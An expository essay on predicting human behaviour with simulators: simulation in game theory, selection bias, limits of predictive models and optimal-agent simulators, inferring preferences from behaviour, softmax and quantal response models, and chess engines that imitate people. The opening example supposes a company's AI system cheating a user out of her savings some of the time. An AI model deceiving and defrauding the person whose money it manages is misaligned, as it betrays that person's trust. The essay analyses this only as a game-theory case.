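People may also change their behaviour because they know someone might simulate them. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse a case in which Alice is considering letting a company's AI system manage her savings of $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it cheats, the company takes everything. Alice can't check what it will do, so she expects to lose her money and refuses. Suppose she can now pay $7,000 to simulate the system and find out, and the system either cannot tell that she has simulated it or cannot react.

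The company doesn't become completely honest, because Alice would then stop paying for checks and cheating would become profitable again. In one equilibrium, the system cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. If the price of simulation halves, the rate of cheating halves too, but Alice checks just as often. Kovařík and colleagues also found games in which the option to simulate leaves both players worse off, for example when cooperation depends on the simulated player being able to keep something private.

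### Asking what the winners did

A behaviour simulator can give bad advice when you ask it what successful people did instead of testing each option. Suppose 1,000 people take a sure 10, and another 1,000 take a 1% chance of 100. About ten people end up with 100, and all of them gambled, so an accurate simulator will return "gamble" when asked what the richest people chose. Testing each option would favour the safe choice, because it earns 10 and the gamble earns 1 on average.

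Part of the trouble is that "ended up rich" is a poor statement of the goal, since it ignores the 990 gamblers who got nothing. But the question can mislead even when success is all that matters. Suppose 990 people learn a language with an app that works for 10% of its users, and 10 people hire a tutor, which works for 90%. There will be about 99 successful app users and 9 successful pupils. Almost 92% of the successful learners used the app, mainly because nearly everyone did. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

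P(action | success) = P(success | action) × P(action) / P(success)

A searcher needs to know how likely she is to succeed if she takes an action, not how many other people take it. Even P(success | action) may mislead her if it comes from people who chose the action themselves. For example, people who hire tutors may be keener to begin with. Testing an action therefore means setting it, regardless of who would choose it, and seeing what follows.

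*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways this confusion can make a program play badly. The program uses a model trained to predict recorded agents and takes whatever action the model predicts. Both problems would remain even if the model predicted those agents as well as possible.

In the first, which the researchers call an auto-suggestive delusion, the program treats its own actions as evidence of something it hasn't seen. For example, an expert trader knows privately whether a share is about to rise or fall and trades accordingly, so every trade in the records makes a profit. A model trained on the records, without the private knowledge, learns that profit follows both buying and selling. A program that follows the model buys or sells at random and loses about half the time, yet the model still predicts a profit after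 every trade. The model treats the program's decision to buy as evidence that the share will rise, as the expert's was, even though the program doesn't have the expert's knowledge. The records contain no losing trades that could have corrected this mistake.

Douglas and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game and five were random. The experts in the training data knew all 15. The model could learn only the ten fixed settings, but it had also learned that an expert who flips the last five switches gets them right, so it overestimated the chance that the lock would open. Further training on the model's own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, corrected its forecasts, cutting the researchers' measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but barely changed how often it found the right combination (16%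 of the time before and 17% after).

The other failure, predictor-policy incoherence, concerns future actions. In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds is the best strategy because it always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose the recorded players all chose at random. Half began with a heart, and half of those won, which is 1/4 of all players. The other half began with a diamond, and a quarter of those won by playing two more, which is 1/8 of all players. Two-thirds of the winners therefore began with a heart, so a program that copies the winners will do so two-thirds of the time. A diamond is the best opening for the program, because every recorded winner who began with one played two more, and the program would do the same. It usually begins with a heart because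 most of the recorded players who began with a diamond then made mistakes.

Retraining on the program's own wins helps here too. The first program wins all the games it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, and its wins are split evenly between the two cards. A second program, trained on those wins, therefore starts with a diamond half the time. The third does so 2/3 of the time, and the fourth 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this leads to optimal play in any game that has a fixed length, a finite number of situations and actions, and only a win or a loss at the end. The proof also requires that the original players tried every action at least some of the time.

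They also tested it on tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A model that simply imitated its training games averaged 0.57 when it went first. Asking the same model for a winning game raised the average to 0.71, and two rounds of retraining raised it to 0.83. A perfect player would average close to 1. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily over the two rounds, but this doesn't contradict the proof, which only covers the long run.

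Search avoids this problem when the searcher fixes a complete strategy and plays it to the end. The payoff after an opening diamond then depends on the searcher's own later moves.

### Too many strategies to test

Even in a fairly short game, a searcher can rarely play out every strategy. Six possible actions in each of 20 situations make 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, strategies. Running each one just once, at a million a second, would take a computer about 116 years. The claim that someone can search a simulator for the best strategy is therefore mainly about what is possible in principle.

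If the choice in one situation has no effect on the others, the searcher can find the best action for each situation separately, which takes only 6 × 20 = 120 tests. When the choices do affect one another, she has to take the best option at each of her own decisions and an average at each chance event or move by someone else. Gelman's post describes a paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007 on why this is hard. Maximising alone is fairly simple, and so is averaging alone, but combining them requires following the tree of decisions branch by branch. They proposed estimating the value of the whole tree from a random sample of its branches. The most natural estimate was biased, so they developed two ways to correct it.

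A faster computer also makes the optimizer's curse worse by allowing more strategies to be tested. If all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ strategies were equally good and had independent, bell-shaped errors, the winner would look about 8 standard errors better than it was. Part of any extra computing time is better used for more runs of the leading strategies than for testing new ones.

### Planning around one's own lapses

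Sometimes the planner has to predict her own behaviour. Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) devised the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version is also well known. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will find a less helpful reviewer and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't write it, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never do it.

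Actualists hold that she should decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she agreed. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Both sides accept that she can write the review. In the search, the actualist puts her later conduct in *M* with other people's behaviour, while the possibilist puts it in *s* with her other choices.

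The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. Procrastinate agrees to write the review, as possibilism requires, but she doesn't write it and the student gets no job. Possibilism would still require her to agree however terrible the result of an unwritten review. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the review. With this reply, they concede most of what the actualist wanted for someone who has to answer the student today.

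A friend who knows her habits would surely advise her to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we should say "turn left".

Actualism has the opposite fault, since it seems to excuse people because of their own vices. On this view, Procrastinate has no duty to help, merely because she is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet actualism implies that he should kill one. Actualists answer that ignoring what he will do leads to nine more deaths. That is a good reason for anyone who has to plan around him, but it sounds much worse coming from the murderer, who could choose not to kill anyone.

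Jackson and Pargetter were actualists who accepted part of the possibilist answer. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they say that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both, but she can still do everything she ought, because if she did say yes and write, saying yes would not lead to an unwritten review and she would have had no duty to say no. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that the right set of options depends on which question one is asking. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, make the division explicit by proposing two kinds of "ought". Timmerman explains that the practical kind takes a person's shortcomings into account and may require her to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse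 later.

The same question arises when only the planner's own interests are at stake. In an example from Christopher Woodard, Smith would benefit from a flight, but she is afraid of flying and won't board the plane if she buys a ticket. Woodard finds it hard to believe that her not boarding is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket, and he seems right for a planner who only wants to avoid wasting money.

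Real planners are seldom certain that they will fail. If we assign invented values of 10 to agreeing and writing the review, 6 to declining, and 0 to agreeing but not writing it, then agreeing has the higher expected payoff when Procrastinate is more than 60% likely to write the review. That estimate has to be about her in particular. If she declined because most professors never finish their reviews, she would be making the card-playing program's mistake. Her own record is better evidence, although people can mispredict their own lapses, including what they will forget.

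Procrastinate may also be able to make herself more likely to write the review. Goldman later proposed that someone is able to perform a future action only if she would perform it if she now wanted to. By that test, the review is not yet an option for Procrastinate, because wanting now to write it won't get it written. If promising the student a draft by Friday would get it written, she should add that promise to the strategies she compares. Hieronymi (2026) notes in *Prediction and Decision* that philosophers have concentrated on unhappy cases like Procrastinate's, and suggests that we can understand them better by starting with happy ones, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

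## Why can real behaviour not be read off a simulator of optimal play?

A proposer who has a simulator of real responders can search it for the best offer. Someone who has only a simulator of an optimal responder can't go the other way and work out how real responders behave. The proof takes four steps:

1. An optimal-agent simulator takes a situation, a goal and any stated limits, and its output depends on nothing else.
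2. Two populations can share all three and still behave differently, because they have different habits or make different mistakes.
3. The simulator gives the same output for both, so any rule that turns this output into a prediction makes the same prediction for both.
4. That prediction is wrong about at least one of them.

Let *x* be the situation, goal and limits, *o*(*x*) the optimal answer, and *g* the rule that turns optimal answers into predictions. The prediction for both populations is *g*(*o*(*x*)), so if they behave in different ways, *b*₁ and *b*₂, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

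Two invented populations of responders in the ultimatum game illustrate this. Everyone in both populations wants only coins, knows the rules and has a minute to reply. The first is the population for which the best offer was 4 coins. In the second, low offers are less likely to provoke responders into a refusal they will regret.

| Offer | First population accepts | Second population accepts | Proposer's expected payoff with the second | Optimal responder |
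|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 5.4 | accepts |
| 2 | 35% | 80% | 6.4 | accepts |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | 6.65 | accepts |
| 4 | 90% | 100% | 6.0 | accepts |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | accepts |

The best offer is 4 coins to the first population and 3 to the second, but the last column is the same for both, so a proposer could not work out these different offers from it. Any single prediction of how often people accept 1 coin will also be wrong by at least 20 percentage points for one of the populations.

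The same difficulty arises within a single population. An optimal rule usually picks out one action for each situation, so it can't explain why two people in the same situation choose differently. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists who study sequences of choices usually assume that each person is also responding to something private, such as a passing whim, that the researcher can't observe. Everyone may then be choosing optimally even though their choices look random to the researcher. But to predict how many people will choose each action, the researcher has to know how these private influences vary, which the optimal rule doesn't specify.

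### No room for mistakes

A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 1 scores 0, and lower probabilities score further below 0. Suppose 100 responders from the first population receive an offer of 3 coins, and 60 accept. Four forecasts would score as follows, using natural logarithms:

| Forecast chance of acceptance | Total score |
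|---|---|
| 60% | −67.3 |
| 50% | −69.3 |
| 99% | −184.8 |
| 100% | −∞ |

The last forecast, the optimal responder's, gives refusal a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single refusal makes the whole score minus infinity, however many acceptances there are. Similarly, a gambler who bets everything on acceptance each time loses it all at the first refusal.

People often make choices that an equilibrium model says have zero probability. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten sets of experiments, with 142 two-player games and almost 14,000 choices. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium gave zero probability to something that at least one participant did. Researchers usually repair such a model by assuming that people sometimes choose at random. According to *General Social Agents* (2025),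 20–30% random play fits observed behaviour well, but nobody could have worked out that figure from the rules of the games.

Scoring predictions by counting correct guesses would avoid the logarithm's infinite penalty, but a proposer needs to know more than the most likely reply. The best guesses about the first population are that they refuse 1 or 2 coins and accept 3 or more, though for an offer of 3, "accept" is right only 60 times out of 100. A proposer who treats these guesses as certain will offer 3 coins and earn 4.2 on average, but an offer of 4 would earn 5.4. Wolpert (2018), in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, argues that an outside analyst should therefore start from a probability distribution over what the players might do. If the analyst then needs a single prediction, the best one depends on how it will be used.

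### More than one optimal answer

Optimality can also fail to predict behaviour even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose two people are walking towards each other on a narrow path. They pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and each of these is an equilibrium. In an interview with Filan (2023), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld imagines someone predicting that people will play an equilibrium and being asked, "Well, which ones?" The only answer is that it depends on what the people decide to do.

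Oesterheld would guess that Americans walking towards each other on a path keep to the right, because they drive on the right. Filan replied that this rule fails more often than he would have expected, and that people often switch sides together several times before they get past. Both were drawing on what they knew about pedestrians, since the payoffs are the same on either side of the path and so don't determine which side people will choose.

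Wright and Leyton-Brown faced this problem in many of their games. For each game, they chose the equilibrium that best fitted the test data, which a real forecaster would not yet have, and they also allowed for some random play. Even with these advantages, equilibrium predicted significantly worse than the best behavioural model in six of the ten data sets, and in all ten combined.

### Unusual goals or ordinary mistakes?

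A defender of optimal models might reply that the two populations of responders must want different things. Perhaps the first cares more about fairness, and a simulator given the right goals would reproduce what each population does.

Any behaviour is optimal for some goal. For example, if a goal gives a reward of 1 for each action a person actually takes and 0 for any other, that person pursues it perfectly. But because such a goal can fit any behaviour, a modeller has to know the behaviour before writing the goal down. Replying that people are optimising a different goal is therefore useful only if there is some way to discover what they really want.

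Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goal. They imagine an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a goal, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and bias. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) is the observed behaviour. One possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever goal it is given, so every goal belongs to some pair that fits.

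Consider a responder who refuses 2 coins and accepts 4. Here are four explanations:

| What the responder wants | How the responder pursues it |
|---|---|
| Coins | Sensibly, except that low offers cause angry mistakes |
| Coins, but not from an unfair split | Perfectly |
| To have as few coins as possible | Backwards, by planning as the first responder does for the opposite goal |
| Nothing | By following a habit |

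All four explanations predict the same replies. Most people would dismiss the third at once and would naturally object that it is needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether preferring simple explanations would solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Simplicity doesn't help, because it can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner turns the first explanation into the third, so the two programs are about equally long. The fourth explanation, "wants nothing, acts like this", is among the simplest. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone, and the fourth explanation adds hardly anything to that program.

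The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how far each choice falls short of the goal. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the participants' goals and biases would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over Allais's gambles. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, though only if they already knew that explanation.

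Watching people in more situations helps to work out their goals if they choose well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists extra environments among the things that narrow down the possible goals. But watching more situations isn't enough if people may be choosing badly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) points out that someone who pursues a goal across many tasks looks exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and does as badly as possible at it in every task.

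Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, a very strong hand that Bob can beat only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want money and think, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the unlikely pair. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either would lead her to call.

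We might settle the question by seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. That would work for most people, but only because we already assume a lot about how they pursue their goals. If Alice were a computer program, we could instead look inside to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but we would have to be sure we understood what each part of the program represents.

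These errors can lead to poor results for anyone trying to help. If every goal remains possible, then whatever the helper does, the result for some goal will fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### What an observer has to assume

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

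One option is to assume that people choose fairly well and infer what they want from their choices. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the results improved route quality by 16–24%. The assumption is reasonable here because most travellers want to reach the destination they set out for.

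The opposite option is to fix the goal and infer the person's beliefs and limits. Jarrett and colleagues designed inverse decision modelling to allow this, or any mixture of the two. The modeller chooses which parameters to fix and estimates the rest from behaviour. For example, a hospital could specify what doctors ought to aim for, then ask how flexible a doctor's decisions seem, or how optimistic the doctor's beliefs are. Jarrett and colleagues agree that the modeller has to assume something, but it needn't be perfect rationality. They also say that the estimates describe the doctor "as if" these were the causes of the behaviour, and they make no claim about what goes on in the doctor's head.

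In theory, a wrong assumption about how people choose can do a lot of harm when inferring their goals. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error, while a common model of noisy choice tolerates many kinds. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. In its experiments, however, more accurate models of people consistently gave more accurate goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of people will ever be free of errors, so in practice we need to know which errors are tolerable.

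Real observers also have fewer records than Armstrong and Mindermann's imaginary one, and explanations that fit past behaviour equally well may predict different behaviour in a new situation. Suppose a responder refuses 2 coins, and we don't know whether this is to punish greed or because of a misunderstanding of the rules. If a roll of the dice sets the next offer, there is no greed to punish, so a responder who was punishing greed should accept 2 coins, while one who misunderstood the rules may still refuse. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related problem. Past behaviour doesn't fully reveal what an agent believes about how the world works, so when conditions change, several actions may be consistent with the record.

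### The perfect forecaster

One objection to the four-step proof is that forecasting is itself a task an agent can do optimally. If an agent's goal is to predict people accurately, its optimal action is to report how they really behave. A simulator of that agent would be both an optimal-agent simulator and a behaviour simulator.

The first part of this is correct, and logarithmic scoring shows why. Suppose a responder accepts with probability *q* and the forecaster reports *r*. The expected score is

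*q* ln *r* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*)

Its slope with respect to *r* is *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* = *q*. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true probability. For an offer of 3 coins, this is 60% for the first population and 95% for the second.

But the forecaster needs information that identifies the population it is facing. If it has only the rules of the game and the fact that the responders want coins, its situation is the same in both cases, and the proof applies to it as to any other optimal agent. Suppose we also give it the acceptance rates of both populations and the fact that it is equally likely to face either. Its best forecast for an offer of 3 coins is then 77.5%, which is optimal given this information but doesn't match the acceptance rate of either population.

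Suppose the forecaster now watches five responders from the first population receive an offer of 1 coin, and one accepts while four refuse. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this is the first population rises from 50% to 84%, and the forecast for an offer of 3 coins falls to 66%. If it sees ten replies with two acceptances, the forecast falls to 61%. The forecaster reasoned perfectly throughout, and its forecasts improved because it had more facts about the responders.

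A more intelligent forecaster could get more out of the same facts, and it might predict refusals from evidence that looks nothing like records of ultimatum games, such as brain scans or human evolution. But those are still facts about people, and no amount of thought about the rules and payoffs would replace them, because the rules and payoffs are consistent with both populations. How people actually play is a question of fact, as Kadane and Larkey insisted about other players' moves, and the optimal answer alone doesn't settle it.

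### Optimisers with human limits

Many researchers try to make an optimal agent behave more like real people by giving it realistic limits, such as a poor memory or little time to think. The proof still applies whenever two populations share the same limits but behave differently. For example, two groups may each have a minute to reply and use it differently. As the list of limits grows more detailed, fewer populations fit it, and eventually it may fit only one. The model then predicts that population correctly, but only after someone has found out what its limits are.

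Even a single number can be hard to guess. In one well-known model, people differ in how many steps of strategic reasoning they take, and a 2004 paper recommended setting the average to 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that average from their pooled data and got a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59.

Such a model can still be worth building, because it may need fewer records than a direct imitation of behaviour and may extend better to conditions nobody has seen. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that assumed Danish car owners choose well, estimated what they want, and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most people better off, raised more revenue and cut pollution. These forecasts depend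 on the assumption that owners choose well, but records of past purchases alone would have been little help in predicting the effects of the new taxes.

Even if a model predicts behaviour perfectly, we may not be able to tell which of its parts are goals and which are limits. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, the philosopher Aronowitz describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She switches to the Xi'an noodles because she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles.

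On one model, the diner has fixed preferences but only a hazy view of them, and seeing a similar but worse dish gives her a hint that she likes Xi'an noodles quite a lot. On the other, her preferences are just her tendencies to choose one way or another in each setting. Aronowitz gives the two models the same mathematics, so they make the same predictions. She argues that the theory of ideal choice can't be used to decide between them, because it concerns only what an ideal agent chooses, not how the agent works inside. A waiter who wants to know what the diner will order can use either model. A friend who wants to help her order well has to choose between them, because one of her two choices was a mistake on the first model, but neither was on the second.

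## Can an optimal player be weakened until it plays like a person?

People who play a game badly are usually still trying to play it well, so a modeller might start with optimal play and add mistakes. The simplest way is to have the player pick a random move some fixed share of the time. But this makes a disastrous move as likely as a slightly bad one, and people tend to take more care to avoid disasters.

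### Making costly mistakes rarer

The softmax rule, also called the logit rule, links the chance of a mistake to its cost. The probability of choosing option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*λu*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*λu*(*b*))

where *u*(*a*) is the payoff from *a*, the sum runs over all the options *b*, and *λ* is a number called the precision. Suppose there are three options:

| Precision | Payoff 1.0 | Payoff 0.8 | Payoff 0.2 |
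|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |

At a precision of zero, the agent chooses at random, and as the precision rises, it gets closer to always choosing the best option. At a precision of 2, it is more than three times as likely to make the mistake that loses 0.2 as the one that loses 0.8.

The same rule follows if the agent adds a random error to the payoff of each option and then picks whichever looks best, provided the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) explains that the "error" may be a miscalculation or something the agent cares about that the modeller left out.

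Softmax gives every option some probability, so one surprising choice no longer makes a forecast's logarithmic score infinitely bad. But softmax can't represent a mistake that most people make, whatever value its precision parameter takes.

The first population of responders in the ultimatum game makes such a mistake. They want only coins, but they accept 1 coin just 20% of the time and 2 coins 35% of the time. Under softmax, accepting must be at least as likely as refusing, because it pays more. With a precision of about 0.55, softmax correctly predicts that they accept 4 coins 90% of the time, but it also predicts that they accept 1 coin 63% of the time and 2 coins 75% of the time. A proposer who used this model to choose an offer would offer 2 coins and expect to earn 6. The offer would actually earn 2.8, about half of what an offer of 4 earns.

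### Players who allow for one another's mistakes

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied this kind of rule to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes mistakes and takes account of how often the others make them.

Suppose a hider chooses between an attic and a cellar, and a seeker searches one of them. The seeker earns 4 coins for finding the hider in the attic and 1 coin in the cellar. The hider earns 1 coin for escaping. In the ordinary equilibrium, the seeker searches each place half the time, even though the attic offers a bigger prize, because a hider who expected the seeker to favor one place would always choose the other. The hider chooses the attic 20% of the time.

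If both players instead follow softmax with a precision of 1, the seeker searches the attic about 72% of the time and the hider chooses it about 39% of the time. Each figure is the softmax response to the other. When the hider is in the attic 39% of the time, searching there earns 1.56 coins on average and searching the cellar earns 0.61, so softmax gives a 72% chance of searching the attic. When the seeker searches the attic 72% of the time, the hider escapes more often in the cellar, so softmax gives a 39% chance of hiding in the attic. The model therefore predicts that the seeker favors the bigger prize, whereas the ordinary equilibrium does not.

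McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from several experiments, and many other researchers have since done the same. Haile and colleagues report that the fit is often very good. They quote Camerer, Ho and Chong, who wrote in 2004 that the model almost always explains the direction in which people depart from equilibrium.

However, a good fit in a single game may mean little. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors can follow a different distribution for each action, the model can reproduce any behaviour in which players take every action at least occasionally. For example, we could explain why 80% of responders refuse an offer of 1 coin by supposing that people undervalue accepting by 2 coins 80% of the time and overvalue it by 8 coins otherwise. These errors average zero, as the theory requires, but similar errors could explain any other refusal rate.

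Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out that the usual assumptions make the model testable. If the errors for all actions are independent and follow the same distribution, players must choose better-paying actions more often than worse ones. The behavior of the responders who mostly refuse 1 coin violates this prediction. Some later versions let players differ in precision, and *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer) connects these to models in which people reason only a few steps ahead.

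### Weakened chess engines

Researchers have tested weakened optimal players most thoroughly in chess. Chess programs, or engines, don't play perfectly, but they play far better than any person, and websites have recorded an enormous number of human games. Each player also has a rating based on past results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

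Programmers usually weaken an engine by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether this makes an engine play more like a person. The paper's question was which move a person of a given strength will make, rather than which move a player should make.

The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525. Each of nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, contributed 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions. The sample excluded opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

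Researchers first tried 15 versions of Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, with search depths from 1 to 15. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and the deepest version predicted best at almost every level of human skill. The strongest version would therefore be the best choice even for predicting a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than that player.

The pattern was not perfectly regular, because depth 1 predicted better than depth 5. The advantage of a deep search can also be very small. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with three groups of players. For the weakest group, Stockfish matched 36.2% of moves at depth 3, 36.0% at depth 9 and 36.9% at depth 15. Reducing the depth from 15 to 3 didn't make the engine play more like weak players, and the deeper search matched only 0.7 percentage points more of their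 moves.

A stronger engine can predict a person's moves better than a weaker one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player finds the best move in 40% of positions. An engine that always finds it will match the player 40% of the time. Now suppose the engine is weakened so that it goes wrong in half of all positions, regardless of whether the player does. Both find the best move in 20% of positions, and both go wrong in 30%. If they make the same mistake in a tenth of the positions where both go wrong, the engine matches the player only 23% of the time. To get back to 40%, it would have to make the same mistake in two thirds of those positions. A modeller therefore has to reproduce the particular mistakes the player makes as well as their frequency.

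McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself. Copies saved early in its training play badly, so using them is another way to get a weaker player. The best copy matched 46% of human moves, but none was much better at predicting one level of player than another. One intermediate copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

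### Learning from human games

The researchers then built a program, Maia, using a neural network like Leela's but training it to predict human moves. They made nine versions, one for each rating band, and trained each on 12 million games. Maia matched between 46% and 52.9% of moves, depending on the version and the players. For players in the nine bands, every version of Maia predicted moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela, and each did best on players close to the level it was trained on. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's blunders.

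Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare Maia and its successors on the same 884,049 positions:

| Program | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model that received each game as text. Maia-3 is the program that Monroe and colleagues built.

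These programs use information about the players as well as the position. The *Maia-2* tests give the clearest evidence that knowing a player's rating helps. The version of Maia trained on players rated around 1900 matched 53% of the strongest group's moves, while the version trained on players rated around 1100 matched 46%. For the weakest group, the 1100 version did better, matching 51% of moves to the 1900 version's 49%.

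Maia-2 replaces the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input, since people may play differently against a stronger opponent. Using one model also makes the predictions more consistent across skill levels. With the separate versions, the predicted chance of finding the right move could rise from one rating band to the next and then fall again. That chance rose steadily with skill in only 1% of sampled positions, compared with 27% for Maia-2.

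Earlier moves also help predict what a person will play. The best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few details such as whether a player may still castle. Tang and colleagues expected history to have little effect on people's moves too, so they gave Maia-2 only the current position. But when Monroe and colleagues trained a small version of Maia-3 with and without the seven preceding positions, it matched 55.4% of people's moves with them and 54.0% without. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain. History helped most with weaker players, and Monroe and colleagues suggest that this is because it provides information about the person playing. Someone who has just moved a bishop to attack the king will probably continue the attack, even if a better move has appeared elsewhere.

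### When strong players calculate

The original Maia picks a likely human move without looking ahead. Letting it search through possible continuations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The results are different for very strong players, who do calculate ahead, so search may still be useful in programs that imitate people.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a chess model trained on 91 million human games. Allie predicts both what a person would play and how long they would think, and it can search longer where a person would think longer. Search raised its overall accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but it did improve predictions for players rated about 2300 and above.

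Search made much more difference to how strongly Allie played. Versions of it played thousands of games online. Without search, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 against opponents rated around 2500, because it made blunders that such players would avoid. With search, it performed at 2528. One opponent of the version with search wrote that it made "human mistakes", whereas the lowest level of Stockfish made "absurd mistakes".

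Matching a person's strength is different from matching their moves, though. Another version of Allie used the same total amount of search but divided it equally among positions. It matched human moves just as often, 55.9% of the time, but performed at a rating of only 2318 against the strongest opponents.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gives the best evidence that an engine's calculations can help predict strong players' moves. Matilda starts with the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely. Stockfish scores each one, and a small network trained on human games uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for fast games by players rated 3000 or more.

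Carlson trained the same model twice on part of the data, once with engine scores and once without, to test whether the scores were responsible. The scores improved the logarithmic measure of accuracy by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900 and by 9.6% for those rated 3000 or more. They helped most where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the person avoided. Fast games by players below 2800 had no engine scores, so Matilda's small gains there don't show whether search helps to predict ordinary players.

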